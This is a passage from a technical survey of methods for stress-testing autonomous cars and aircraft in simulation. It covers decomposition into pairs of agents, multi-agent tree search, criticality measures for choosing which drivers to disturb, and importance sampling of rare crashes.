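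Better evidence comes from work on driving itself, which adopted a split into pairs that engineers had already used for aircraft facing several intruders. There the aim is to choose the car's actions, and the values are expected rewards. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car to pass a crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians, some of them hidden behind an obstacle. They solved the problem for one pedestrian, combined the values by taking their sum or their minimum, and then added a learned correction. Each approach had a budget of a million training samples. Among the policies with no collisions in 1,000 simulations, they compared the fastest:

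| Policy | Average time to cross |
|---|---|
| Trained on the full scene | 10.70 s |
| Sum over pedestrians | 10.06 s |
| Sum, with correction | 9.84 s |
| Minimum over pedestrians | 9.65 s |
| Minimum, with correction | 8.38 s |

The correction saved 1.27 seconds when the pair values were combined by taking their minimum, but only 0.22 seconds when they were summed. It also has more freedom than the correction in the five-car experiment, because the network adds it to the combined value and can push the result above or below the value of any pair. But these results come from ordinary driving, where nearly every run provides useful experience. A correction for rare failures has far fewer examples to learn from.

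*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to intersections with many cars and pedestrians, without a learned correction. For each possible action, the method takes the lowest probability of success over all the small scenes. The computation grows linearly with the number of cars or of pedestrians. The software chose an action every 0.1 seconds and could not keep up with real time when there were more than seven cars and one pedestrian.

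Their smallest scene has the tested car, one other car and one pedestrian. They chose it to capture the other car yielding to the pedestrian, which no pair that includes the tested car can represent. With steps of 2 metres and 2 metres per second, the scene has about 23 million states, which suggests that three-agent tables are practical for testing too.

Bouton and colleagues warn that using the lowest probability of success among the pairs may make a car too cautious in crowds. For a tester, the same rule can underestimate the risk, because it counts only the riskiest pair, while risks from different drivers add up. If four drivers independently pose a 10 per cent risk each, the rule gives a 10 per cent chance of failure, but the true figure is 34 per cent.

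### Methods that drop the table

Later work mostly still chooses disturbances according to the state but replaces the table. Corso and colleagues (2022) note that the dynamic programming version does not scale to larger state spaces, and they train neural networks to choose the disturbances directly. On the pendulum, which falls over in about 1 in 40,000 runs, their best version estimated the failure probability with an average error of 11 per cent from 50,000 runs, compared with 99 per cent for Monte Carlo sampling. A single network tended to find only one of the two ways to fall, so they trained several at once. Their first attempts with many disturbance variables failed, which is a serious limitation for scenes with many agents.

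*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) improves the training by replacing the yes-or-no test for failure with a smooth score, so that near misses also guide the network. On four systems, the new method's average error was between 6 and 18 per cent, while the best 2022 method had errors between 41 and 94 per cent. The largest system, an F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance, has 13 state variables and six disturbances per step over 200 steps. The five-car scene has 20 state variables and four drivers to disturb, so the method may be able to handle it, but none of the four systems includes more than one other agent.

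Diffusion models can learn to generate whole failing runs instead of one disturbance at a time. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains such a model step by step towards the true distribution of failures, and claims that it captures several kinds of failure and scales to high-dimensional systems. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies diffusion to a traffic intersection, but the disturbances are errors in what the tested car observes, not changes in how other drivers behave. These methods do not assume that pairs can represent the whole scene, but they still learn from simulated runs. A collision that needs three cars and almost never occurs in training is therefore as hard for them to learn as it is for $v_{\text{base}}$.

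## Tree search over several agents at once

Tree search avoids the main restrictions of dynamic programming because it only runs the simulation forwards from one starting point and can treat the tested system as a black box. But with several agents, the engineer has to decide what each branch of the tree represents. If each branch were a joint disturbance, the four drivers with seven disturbances each would produce 2,401 branches at every node.

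The table lists smaller sets of options that researchers have used, with the number of values the search has to keep at each node.

| What the search scores at a node | Four drivers | 30 drivers | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every joint disturbance | 2,401 | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ | Planning with few agents |
| Random seeds | about 177 after 1,000 visits | the same | Finding failures |
| One agent's options at a time | 7, in four layers | 7, in 30 layers | Planning paths for teams |
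| The options of every pair of agents | 294 | 21,315 | Planning for teams |
| Each agent's options separately | 28 | 210 | Planning for teams and games |

They can be compared on a variant of the squeeze between A, ahead of the tested car, and B, behind it. The tested car crashes only if, in one particular step, A makes a major slowdown and B makes a major speedup, each with a probability of 0.001. Every other run ends in a miss and loses 100 points, and the failure bonus is zero. A run therefore scores about −100 if neither deviates, −107 if only one does, and −14 if both do.

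### Seeds as branches

Every second, each of the three pilots can give continuous commands for change of speed, vertical rate and turn rate, up to nine in total. Lee and colleagues replaced these commands with a single seed per step. After each step, their simulator returns only the likelihood of the disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.

1. Reset the simulator. The root of the tree is the empty list of seeds.
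2. At a node that is already in the tree, count the visit. If the node has fewer than $kN^{\alpha}$ seeds, where $N$ is its number of visits, draw a new seed at random and add it.
3. Choose the seed with the highest average reward plus exploration bonus. An untried seed always goes first.
4. Advance the simulator with that seed. It draws every agent's disturbance from the disturbance model. The list of seeds so far identifies the next node.
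5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is not yet in the tree. Add it, and finish the run with random seeds.
6. Update the averages along the path, and save the list if its total reward is the highest so far.

The same seeds from the same start always produce the same run, so the search can return to any situation by replaying the seeds that led to it. It doesn't need to read or save the simulator's state, or set any agent's disturbance directly. The engineer only needs control of the random number generator and a simulator that reports likelihoods. Moss and colleagues point out that reporting likelihoods may require access to the internals of the environment model, even though the tested system remains a black box.

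The rule in step 2 is *progressive widening*. There are practically unlimited seeds, so without the rule the search would draw a new one at every visit and never return to a promising one. Lee and colleagues set $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$ for both two and three aircraft. After 1,000 runs, the root has about $0.5 \times 1000^{0.85} \approx 177$ seeds, and a seed with 100 visits has about 25 successors. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the root would have only about 16 seeds, and the search would go deeper along fewer paths.

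The rule does not depend on the number of agents, so the tree is no wider with 30 drivers than with two. But the seeds produce disturbances at their natural rates. In any one step, a particular driver makes a medium slowdown in one seed in 100, so the 177 seeds at the root have an 83 per cent chance of containing that slowdown. For a major slowdown, the chance is 16 per cent. The combination in the test case occurs in one seed in a million, so the root contains it in about one search in 5,600.

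The search also keeps separate averages for branches that lead to the same situation. In 91 per cent of the seeds, none of the four drivers deviates, so about 160 of the 177 branches at the root are duplicates. This does not happen with the pilots, because their continuous commands practically never repeat.

The search can still build a failure from rare events in successive steps. If A's slowdown shortens the miss distance, the search returns to that seed and draws new seeds for the following step. This doesn't help in the test case, where A's slowdown alone lowers the score. The search cannot keep A's move and redraw B's in the same step, because a new seed changes every agent's draws. The search by Lee and colleagues did find three-aircraft failures. But the Star model had already put the aircraft on converging courses, so many of those failures probably needed no rare combination within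 a single second.

An engineer who knows the disturbance model can have the simulator draw rare disturbances more often. If it picks each of the seven disturbances equally often, the test combination comes up on average once in 49 seeds. The reward must still use the natural probabilities, or the search would no longer look for the most likely failure.

Several other failure searches use progressive widening. Moss and colleagues applied it to seeds in their tests of a flight management system, and they replayed the best seed found so far halfway through each random rollout. Each of their seeds always produces the same waypoint. In traffic, a seed can produce different disturbances in different situations, so replaying the best one may work less well. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) uses *double progressive widening*, which also limits the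 number of next states that can follow one disturbance. Seeds make this second limit unnecessary because each seed leads to exactly one next state from a given state.

Corso and colleagues' survey of black-box validation describes a different kind of tree, in which each node represents a region of the disturbance space and an optimiser finds the best disturbance inside it. This gives the search direct control over the disturbances but requires an optimisation for every new node. The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Halving each agent's range gives 16 regions for four agents and about a billion for 30.

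### One agent per layer

The other sets of options in the table come from planning and games, where researchers want a group of agents to act well. No failure search in the stress-testing literature appears to use them. They could carry over, because the disturbed drivers in a stress test also form a team with one shared reward. However, a planning task usually rewards partial progress, while a stress test may give no useful signal until several drivers take the right actions together.

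A tree search can let the agents choose in turn. Pitanov, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, plan routes for robots on a grid. Each robot can wait or move in one of four directions, so 16 robots have about 150 billion joint moves. The search tree gives each robot its own layer, and the simulator advances only after the last robot has chosen. If a run leaves the tree before every robot has chosen, a default policy fills in the remaining moves.

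For the four drivers, this replaces one layer of 2,401 branches with four layers that have seven branches per node. The full tree is no smaller, since the fourth layer still has 2,401 nodes, but the search can now average results for incomplete choices. It can show that runs in which A slows down tend to score well before it has tried all 343 combinations for the other three drivers.

In the test case, a search that spreads its runs evenly over A's options, then over B's, reaches the crash within 57 runs. The first run creates the root. Each of A's seven options then takes eight runs, one to add it to the tree and seven to try it with each of B's seven options. The default policy chooses actions for C and D, who almost always drive normally.

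The number of runs depends heavily on the order in which the drivers choose. If A and B choose last, the same even search may need 2,801 runs, more than the 2,401 needed to list every joint disturbance. An engineer should therefore put the drivers most likely to cause trouble first, but this requires guessing which drivers those are before the search has found anything.

Adding agents also makes the tree deeper. Over 19 steps, four drivers produce 76 layers and 30 drivers produce 570. Each run adds only one node, so with many agents the tree may never get past the first few time steps, and the default policy then chooses all later actions.

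Agent-by-agent search must control each driver's disturbance, but it can replay the list of choices instead of reading the state if nothing else in the simulator is random. Each layer adds one driver's log-probability to the reward. A later driver's probabilities can depend on the earlier drivers' choices, so the method also handles drivers who do not act independently. The engineer can limit how many drivers deviate by cutting off branches that exceed the limit.

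Pitanov and colleagues tested their planner on maps that force 16 robots to give way to one another. They report that it outperforms a planner that recomputes each robot's shortest path at every step. Their full method also rewards robots for progress along their own shortest paths, so the layers are only part of the reason for the better results.

### Values for pairs of agents

A search can also score small groups of agents and add up the results. Amato and Oliehoek (2014), in *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs*, were the first to do this inside a search tree. They use a *coordination graph*, which has one node per agent and joins agents whose choices affect each other's results. With one term for each joined pair, the estimated value of a joint disturbance $x$ is

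$$\hat Q(x) = \sum_{(i,j)} \hat Q_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Four drivers form six pairs with 49 combinations each, so the search keeps 294 values instead of one for each of the 2,401 joint disturbances. Each value is based on the average total reward of the runs in which the two drivers made those choices. One run updates six values, one for each pair, so the search learns faster than if it kept a separate average for each joint disturbance. With 2,000 runs spread evenly, each pair combination gets about 41 samples, while each joint disturbance gets fewer than one on average.

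The search adds an exploration bonus to every term and picks the joint disturbance with the highest total. Comparing all 2,401 totals to find it would bring back the original growth. *Variable elimination* avoids this by removing one agent at a time. Suppose the graph joins drivers A, B, C, and D in a line.

- For each of B's seven options, find A's best response. This takes 49 comparisons and leaves a list of seven values for B.
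- Add that list to the term for B and C, and find B's best response to each of C's options, with another 49.
- Do the same for C and D, and pick the best of D's seven totals.

This takes 154 comparisons instead of 2,401, and 1,428 for a line of 30 drivers. The search then recovers each driver's choice in reverse order. The result is exactly the best joint disturbance according to the pair values.

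The savings shrink on denser graphs. Removing an agent joins all of its neighbours to one another, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the work as linear in the number of agents but exponential in the size of the groups that form, called the *induced width*. If the graph joins all six pairs of drivers, removing the first driver takes 2,401 comparisons. Storing only 294 values then saves memory and samples, but it doesn't make choosing any faster.

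*Max-plus* replaces the exact calculation with rounds of messages. In each round, every agent sends each neighbour one number for each of the neighbour's options. That number is the best total the sender can contribute if the neighbour picks that option, given the messages from the sender's other neighbours. After a few rounds, every agent picks the option with the highest sum of incoming messages. For 30 fully connected drivers, one round takes about 43,000 comparisons. Max-plus is exact on graphs without loops, but on graphs with loops its answer is approximate and the messages may not converge.

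*Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) combines max-plus with tree search. An exploration bonus added in every round would travel around loops in the graph and grow each time, so the method adds it only at the end. Max-plus also lets the graph change with the state. In the paper's drone delivery task, the graph connects drones that are close together or heading for the same goal.

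#### How far it scales

Amato and Oliehoek compared their factored search with an ordinary tree search over joint actions, using a simulated team of firefighters. With four firefighters and 81 joint actions, the ordinary search did poorly when given few simulations but overtook the factored search when given many. With ten firefighters and 59,049 joint actions, the ordinary search did only slightly better than choosing at random, while the factored versions did much better.

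In Choudhury and colleagues' tests on a simulated computer network, the ordinary tree ran out of memory with more than eight machines. With 32 machines in a ring, variable elimination took about 35 seconds per decision and max-plus about 16, with similar results. In the delivery task, where each drone has ten possible actions, variable elimination took about 40 seconds with eight drones and max-plus about 1 second. Variable elimination quickly ran out of memory as the number of drones grew, while max-plus planned for 48.

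*Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) scales planning to 64 agents on a firefighting task, but only to six on a harder task where robots collect rock samples. It also reports that planning over joint actions works better when there are few agents. With four drivers and a fast simulator, an engineer may therefore be better off keeping all 2,401 branches and running more simulations.

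Some of the graphs were arbitrary, linking moving robots in a fixed line or in pairs even though the robots that needed to coordinate kept changing. These graphs still helped when there were many robots, but that is less reassuring for stress testing. A planner with a missing link may lose some reward, whereas a failure search with no link between A and B has no value for their combination and may never find a crash that depends on it.

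#### What pair values can miss

Pair values can represent a squeeze between two other cars, which the two-car tables in the previous experiments could not. Each run simulates the full scene, and each pair is two disturbed drivers, with the tested car always present. In the test case, the value for A slowing down and B speeding up rises as soon as one run tries them together. In principle, 49 well-chosen runs cover every combination for all six pairs, though in most of those runs the other two drivers would also deviate.

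A failure that needs three drivers is harder to find. Suppose C also has to switch on its turn signal. If C tries all seven options equally often, one in seven runs with the right choices by A and B ends in a crash, so the value for that pair of choices still rises a little. As the search settles on ordinary behaviour for C, that increase disappears. Adding a term for every group of three would fix this, but it would require 1,372 values for four drivers and about 1.4 million for 30.

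Even for two drivers, the sum is only an approximation. The log-probabilities add up exactly if the drivers deviate independently, but the miss distance depends on the closest car, so it is not a sum of one term per pair.

Amato and Oliehoek show that the averages converge to the true value plus an error, even when the true value is a sum of such terms. The error arises because each pair's average also reflects what the other agents were doing in the same runs. It does no harm if the groups share no agents and choose independently of one another, but the six pairs among four drivers share agents. A bound also exists for overlapping groups if the overlap has little effect on the values. Amato and Oliehoek could not prove that their exploration rule meets the conditions, though they expect it to come close.

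Amato and Oliehoek use one reward for the whole team, which is what a stress test produces, while Choudhury and colleagues give each agent its own. A tester could base each driver's reward on its distance from the tested car, but the driver who causes a crash isn't always the one who hits the car. In the squeeze, a collision with B might happen only because A braked.

Using pair values requires control of each driver's disturbance but not access to the tested system's state, since the tree can identify each node by the choices that led to it. A graph that changes with the traffic also requires the vehicles' positions, which the environment model can usually provide.

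### A separate search for each agent

Storing values for each agent separately requires the fewest values. In *Searching with Opponent-Awareness* (2021), every node has one small learning problem per agent, which keeps averages only for that agent's options. The agents' choices together form the joint action, so four drivers need 28 values. Each agent runs its own copy of the search and uses the other agents' learning problems to predict what they will do.

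One shared copy would be enough for a failure search, but the four drivers could all make the same choice in every run. This happens if they start with the same averages, use the same exploration constant and break ties in the same order, because they all receive the same total reward after each run. The search then tries only seven of the 2,401 joint disturbances, such as all four drivers slowing down. Breaking ties at random prevents this.

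The drivers can still lead one another away from a failure. In the test case, let $y$ be the share of runs in which B speeds up. Slowing down then averages $-107 + 93y$ for A, and driving normally averages $-100 - 7y$, so slowing down looks better only if $y$ is above 7 per cent. Early on, B tries all seven options about equally, so $y$ is about 14 per cent and slowing down correctly looks better. If the search explores too little and B speeds up in less than 7 per cent of runs, slowing down looks like a mistake for A. The same holds for B with the roles reversed.

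Pitanov and colleagues describe earlier work that goes further by building a fully separate, ordinary tree for each agent. It runs the resulting plans together in the simulator and corrects the trees by the difference between the expected and the actual score. This worked well with many agents, in a setting without obstacles and with frequent rewards. In the test case, though, slowing down would lose 7 points and gain nothing in A's tree, and the same would be true of speeding up in B's tree. The combined plan would have everyone driving normally, so the expected and actual scores would match and the trees would not be corrected.

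Dec-MCTS, a method for robot teams, also searches with one tree per robot. According to Choudhury and colleagues, it does not apply when an action has a random effect on the next state, because each robot chooses its next state directly. This makes Dec-MCTS a poor fit for stress testing, where the next state also depends on how the tested car reacts.

Amato and Oliehoek tried a compromise that builds one tree for each pair of agents. Each tree contains only that pair's history, which makes it small and quick to learn. On a sensor task, the method settled on poor plans because the pairs' separate histories lost information about where the target had been. They also show that this version may never converge. In traffic, the tree for cars A and B would contain no record of car C's false turn signal two seconds earlier, although the tested car might still be reacting to it.

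### Changing one or two agents at a time

Recent planning methods keep a short list of joint actions and extend it with small changes. In 2025, MALinZero assumed that each agent's contribution to the return simply adds up. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NonZero*, argue that this misses cases in which two agents gain only by changing together. They score a pair of changes, $u$ by one agent and $v$ by another, by the *mixed difference*

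$$\Delta^2_{u,v} = \eta(a^{(u,v)}) - \eta(a^{(u)}) - \eta(a^{(v)}) + \eta(a),$$

where $\eta(a)$ is the predicted return of the current joint action $a$, and the superscripts mark which changes apply. It measures how much the two changes achieve together beyond the sum of their separate effects. In the test case, it is $-14 + 107 + 107 - 100 = 100$. Each change alone loses 7 points, but together they gain 86.

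Tang and colleagues report that their method outperforms strong existing methods with the same search budgets on a matrix game and two benchmarks based on the computer game StarCraft. They prove only that it converges to joint actions that can't be improved much by changing the actions of one or two agents, so it could miss a failure that requires three drivers to change their actions at once.

There is also reason to doubt the predictions themselves. The predicted return is an increasing function of a weighted score of the joint action. If that score is a sum of one term per agent, as the description suggests, the formula cannot represent the test case. When each driver's deviation lowers the sum, both together lower it further, so the model would have to predict that both drivers deviating is worse than either one alone.

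A tester can avoid the problem by simulating the changes instead of predicting them. Starting from normal driving, simulating every change by one or two drivers in a single step takes 240 runs for four drivers and 15,840 for 30. This is practical for a few important moments in an encounter, but not at every node of the search tree.

The search can also take candidate actions from the solutions to smaller problems. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) first solves every one-on-one and two-on-one contest between two opposing teams. At each new node, the search draws joint actions from those solutions, then adds a few shortest-path moves and some random joint actions so that it does not depend entirely on the small contests.

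The two-car tables from dynamic programming could play the same role in a stress test. Each table would supply candidate disturbances for one driver, and the tree search would try them together in the full scene. In the test case the tables would supply no candidates, so the search would depend on the random additions unless the engineer also solved the three-car scene.

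## Choosing which agents to disturb

Most of the searches described so far need less computation when fewer agents may deviate, so an engineer can also reduce the work by choosing a few agents before the search begins. A scene with 30 agents contains 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Running 2,000 iterations on every triple would take about 8 million runs. If the engineer knew which three agents mattered, one search would be enough. With seven options per agent, that search would have 343 possible joint disturbances per step, compared with $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ if all 30 agents could deviate.

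Engineers usually choose which agents to disturb using a *criticality measure*, a score of how much danger an agent poses to the system under test. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, uses "critical" to describe whole scenarios that could cause harm, but choosing agents requires a separate score for each one.

### Scoring each agent

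The simplest scores assume that everyone keeps moving as they are now. For a car ahead in the same lane, the *time to collision* is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{g}{\Delta v},$$

where $g$ is the gap and $\Delta v$ is the speed at which it closes. If the gap is not closing, there is no time to collision. The deceleration needed to avoid the crash, if the car ahead holds its speed, is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2g} = \frac{\Delta v}{2\,\text{TTC}}.$$

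Two cars can have the same time to collision but not be equally dangerous. When the time to collision is four seconds, a closing speed of 5 metres per second requires gentle braking of 0.6 m/s², and a closing speed of 20 metres per second requires 2.5 m/s².

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades test cases by the deceleration they require. For cases where a car cuts in, the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), compares this deceleration with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than 99 per cent of those drivers used.

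The *closest predicted distance* also covers vehicles in other lanes, and aircraft:

$$d_{\min} = \min_{0 \le t \le H} \lVert r + v\,t \rVert,$$

where $r$ is the agent's position relative to the tested system, $v$ its relative velocity and $H$ the look-ahead time. It is the miss distance, predicted in advance.

None of these scores accounts for what an agent might do next. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, multiply the probability of each manoeuvre by the danger it creates and add up the products:

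$$C_i(s) = \sum_{u_i} P(u_i \mid s)\,P(A_i \mid s, u_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is a manoeuvre of vehicle $i$, and $A_i$ is a crash between vehicle $i$ and the tested car. A manoeuvre scores low if it is very dangerous but extremely rare, or common but harmless.

An invented motorway scene shows how the scores differ. The tested car drives at 30 metres per second among four others. The closest distance is calculated over the next five seconds, treating the cars as points. The last column counts only each car's most dangerous manoeuvre.

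| Car | Position and speed | Time to collision | Deceleration needed | Closest distance | Probability × danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same lane, 40 m ahead, 25 m/s | 8 s | 0.3 m/s² | 15 m | brakes hard: 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002 |
| B | next lane, 12 m ahead, 30 m/s | none | none | 12.5 m | cuts in: 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001 |
| C | same lane, 20 m behind, 30 m/s | none | none | 20 m | speeds up: 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.000005 |
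| D | same lane, 20 m ahead of A, 25 m/s | none (A is between) | none | 35 m | brakes hard: 0.002 × 0 = 0 |

Time to collision and needed deceleration select A. Closest distance and the product select B.

With any of these scores, the procedure is the same:

1. Score every agent in the current state.
2. Let the search choose disturbances for the $m$ agents with the highest scores.
3. Let all the others behave normally, which includes reacting to the disturbed agents.
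4. Advance the simulation one step and score everyone again.

Rescoring lets different agents cause trouble in turn. It can also change the selected agent halfway through a manoeuvre, so an engineer may want to keep an agent selected until its manoeuvre ends. If the other agents behave randomly, the engineer also has to fix their random seeds.

### One adversary in natural traffic

Feng and colleagues set out to estimate how often a self-driving car crashes, not to find its most likely failure. They first built a simulation of natural motorway traffic from driving data recorded in Michigan. Every second, each vehicle independently picks one of 33 manoeuvres (31 accelerations and two lane changes) with the frequencies found in the data. Their test then changes at most one vehicle at a time, the one with the highest criticality $C_i$, and leaves all the others natural. The selected vehicle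 $c$ draws its manoeuvre from

$$q(u_c \mid s) = \varepsilon\,P(u_c \mid s) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{P(u_c \mid s)\,P(A_c \mid s,u_c)}{C_c(s)}.$$

A share $\varepsilon$ of the draws follows natural behaviour, and the rest favours dangerous manoeuvres. To correct for this, the test multiplies each crash's weight by $P/q$ for every adjusted manoeuvre, as in the training targets for the five-car scene. In the invented scene, suppose cutting in is B's only dangerous manoeuvre and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. B then cuts in with probability 0.5025 instead of 0.005, and a crash that follows has about a hundredth of the weight of a crash under natural behaviour.

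The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, as long as the test never gives zero probability to anything that can lead to a crash in the natural simulation. The natural share $\varepsilon$ guarantees this condition. Errors in the traffic model still carry over to the estimated crash rate.

The danger term requires a model of the tested car, but testers treat the car's software as a black box. Feng and colleagues substituted standard models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes. The test adjusted only about 1.5 per cent of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

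In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced the fixed $\varepsilon$ with a neural network that sets how likely the selected vehicle is to attack. The criticality measure still selects the vehicle and the dangerous manoeuvre. Almost all moments in traffic are uneventful and the network learns nothing from them, so they trained it only on the critical ones. In one of their experiments, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

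The table shows the number of tests each method needed for an estimate precise to within 30 per cent.

| Test | Natural traffic | One selected vehicle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: rule-based car, 400 m of motorway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021: learned driving policy, 400 m of motorway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023: two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
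| 2023: three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023: roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| 2023: real car on a motorway test track, with simulated traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |

The natural-traffic figure for the real car must be a calculation, since nobody could drive 25 million tests. The speed-ups are also rough. Feng and colleagues repeated the 2021 test of the learned policy ten times for each of three values of $\varepsilon$, and the average number of tests ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, well below the 23,200 in the table.

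Long trips are hard for the 2021 method because it multiplies the corrections together. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each adjusted moment in which the selected vehicle drives harmlessly can double the run's weight. At about six adjustments per mile, a 25-kilometre trip has around 100, so a few runs with very large weights could dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method was significantly limited in distance and duration.

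In another reported version, the network learned from the traffic it was steering. It caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A search that finds a growing number of failures therefore does not necessarily cover the ones that matter.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The approach has since moved to city streets. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test town, and the two-part study by Liu and colleagues develops this further. Their test still selects one vehicle, by the same criticality formula. (The 2026 formula for $q$, as printed, leaves out the natural share, although the text describes the same weighted average. Without that share, the guarantee of unbiasedness would fail.)

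The traffic model now includes human error. At each step, a driver may fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues adjust the probabilities of these errors until the simulated crashes match crash records. The simulated drivers crash $2.93 \times 10^{-6}$ times per mile, compared with $3.00 \times 10^{-6}$ in Michigan, but the adjustment probably accounts for much of this agreement.

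Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, simulating natural traffic would have been enough, because an estimate precise to within 30 per cent takes about 30 crashes, or 10,000 simulated miles. Selecting which vehicles to disturb is useful for systems that rarely crash.

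*SaFeR* (2026) also attacks with a single "critical background vehicle", which it restricts to moves that are likely under a learned traffic model.

### The car two places ahead

In the motorway scene, D has the lowest score in every column, yet it can cause a crash that A cannot. If D brakes to a stop at 6 m/s², A reacts after 1.5 seconds and has to brake at about 9 m/s² to avoid hitting D. The tested car reacts half a second after A and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², so it hits A at about 8 m/s. If A had braked at 6 m/s² on its own, the tested car would have stopped 21 metres short.

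D never touches the tested car, so $P(A_D \mid s, u_D)$ is zero for every action D can take. Rescoring helps only after D has braked, when A's score jumps, and D still brakes only at its natural rate. The same problem occurs when one drone sets off a chain reaction among others, because ranking by distance can put that drone near the bottom.

To justify selecting one vehicle, Feng and colleagues cite US records for 2018, in which 91.5 per cent of fatal traffic injuries occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. But such records count the vehicles in the crash, so a driver who braked and drove on would probably not appear.

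Even if such chains are common, the estimate is correct on average over many tests, but a single test can be far off. Suppose that the tested car crashes in 1 in 10 million natural runs because of a direct manoeuvre, and equally often because of a chain that starts with a car like D. A test of 100,000 runs measures the direct crashes well, but only about one such test in 100 contains a chain crash. The other 99 give half the true rate, with a narrow margin of error. The one with the chain crash gives about 50 times the true rate, because a chain crash keeps nearly its full weight.

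The 2021 comparison limits how common such chains can have been in that simulation, because the total crash rate and the rates of five crash types were within 30 per cent of those in natural traffic. Chain crashes within that margin could have gone unnoticed, and simulated city traffic may produce more of them.

### Finding the indirect causes

One alternative is to remove each agent in turn, as in the removal test, and rerun the scene to see how the miss distance changes. This takes 30 extra runs for 30 agents. But before any failure has happened, it measures only the effect of what each agent is already doing, so removing D while it drives steadily changes little.

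Making each agent misbehave in turn works better. With the six deviations from the driving example, this takes 180 runs for 30 agents, and D's braking would stand out. Because each run disturbs only one agent, this method would miss a squeeze between two cars. Simulating every pair of deviations could reveal it, but is practical at only a few moments.

Using an *influence graph* can take much less computation. The graph has an arrow from one agent to another if the second reacts to the first. The engineer scores the agents that could hit the tested car and those that influence them. In the motorway scene, the arrows run from D to A and from A to the tested car. If D brakes hard with probability 0.002, A responds late half the time, and the tested car then crashes one time in five, D scores 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0002, twice as much as B.

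The traffic model may already contain these arrows. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, a driver following another car reacts only to that car. If the rules are hidden, the engineer can disturb each agent once and record which others change course, which again takes about 30 runs. Drones need more care because one manoeuvre can create new arrows within a second.

Learned attention is another option. An engineer can train a network to predict the miss distance from the positions and speeds of all the agents, with an internal weight for each one, and disturb the agents with the largest weights. Scoring the agents then takes little compute, but the training runs take more. The weights show which agents the network used for its prediction, which may not be the ones that caused the outcome. A network trained on few chain crashes is also unlikely to give D a large weight.

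If both the simulator and the driving software are differentiable, gradients can replace the trial runs. In *SAGA*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) adjust the actions of other vehicles using the gradient, which measures how a small change in each action affects the outcome. They report that searches without gradients needed more than 150 iterations on average and caused collisions in only 45 per cent of cases, and they claim a success rate 25 per cent higher for their method. The size of the gradient could also show which agents matter, including those that affect the outcome indirectly. However, the method needs gradients from the driving software, so it no longer treats that software as a black box.

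None of these experiments compares selection rules with one another. The two Feng studies compare one rule with natural traffic, and Wang and colleagues compare search methods. A fair comparison would use scenes with known direct and indirect failures and give every rule the same number of simulations, including those used for scoring.

### Bias towards expected failures

Selection steers a search towards the failures that its measure is designed to capture. In adaptive stress testing, if the search disturbs only the selected agents and all others behave in the most likely way, it can never find a failure that starts with an unselected agent. The natural-traffic tests are less restrictive, because D still brakes occasionally. The share $\varepsilon$, though, only protects against a wrong guess about what the selected vehicle should do, and does not make the test try a different vehicle.

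The stand-in for the tested car also introduces bias. Feng and colleagues calculate how dangerous a manoeuvre is for a typical driver, so one that only the tested software handles badly scores too low. Testers most want to find these unusual weaknesses.

A simple safeguard is to pick the agents at random in some runs. If 400 of 2,000 runs disturb three random agents out of 30, each agent is disturbed in about 40 runs, and each pair is disturbed together in about three. The engineer can then check how the measure ranked the agents behind the failures in those 400 runs. If several of them ranked low, the measure is missing a kind of failure.

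## Training several adversarial agents together

Once an engineer has chosen which agents to disturb, a tree search or a neural network can decide how those agents act together. A tree search has to be run again for each starting position. A neural network can learn from many simulated encounters and then react to whatever the system under test does. Researchers have built such networks in two ways. A *central network* sees the whole scene and sets every agent's disturbances. With a *shared policy*, each adversarial agent runs its own copy of one network and acts on what it can observe.

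### One network for all the pedestrians

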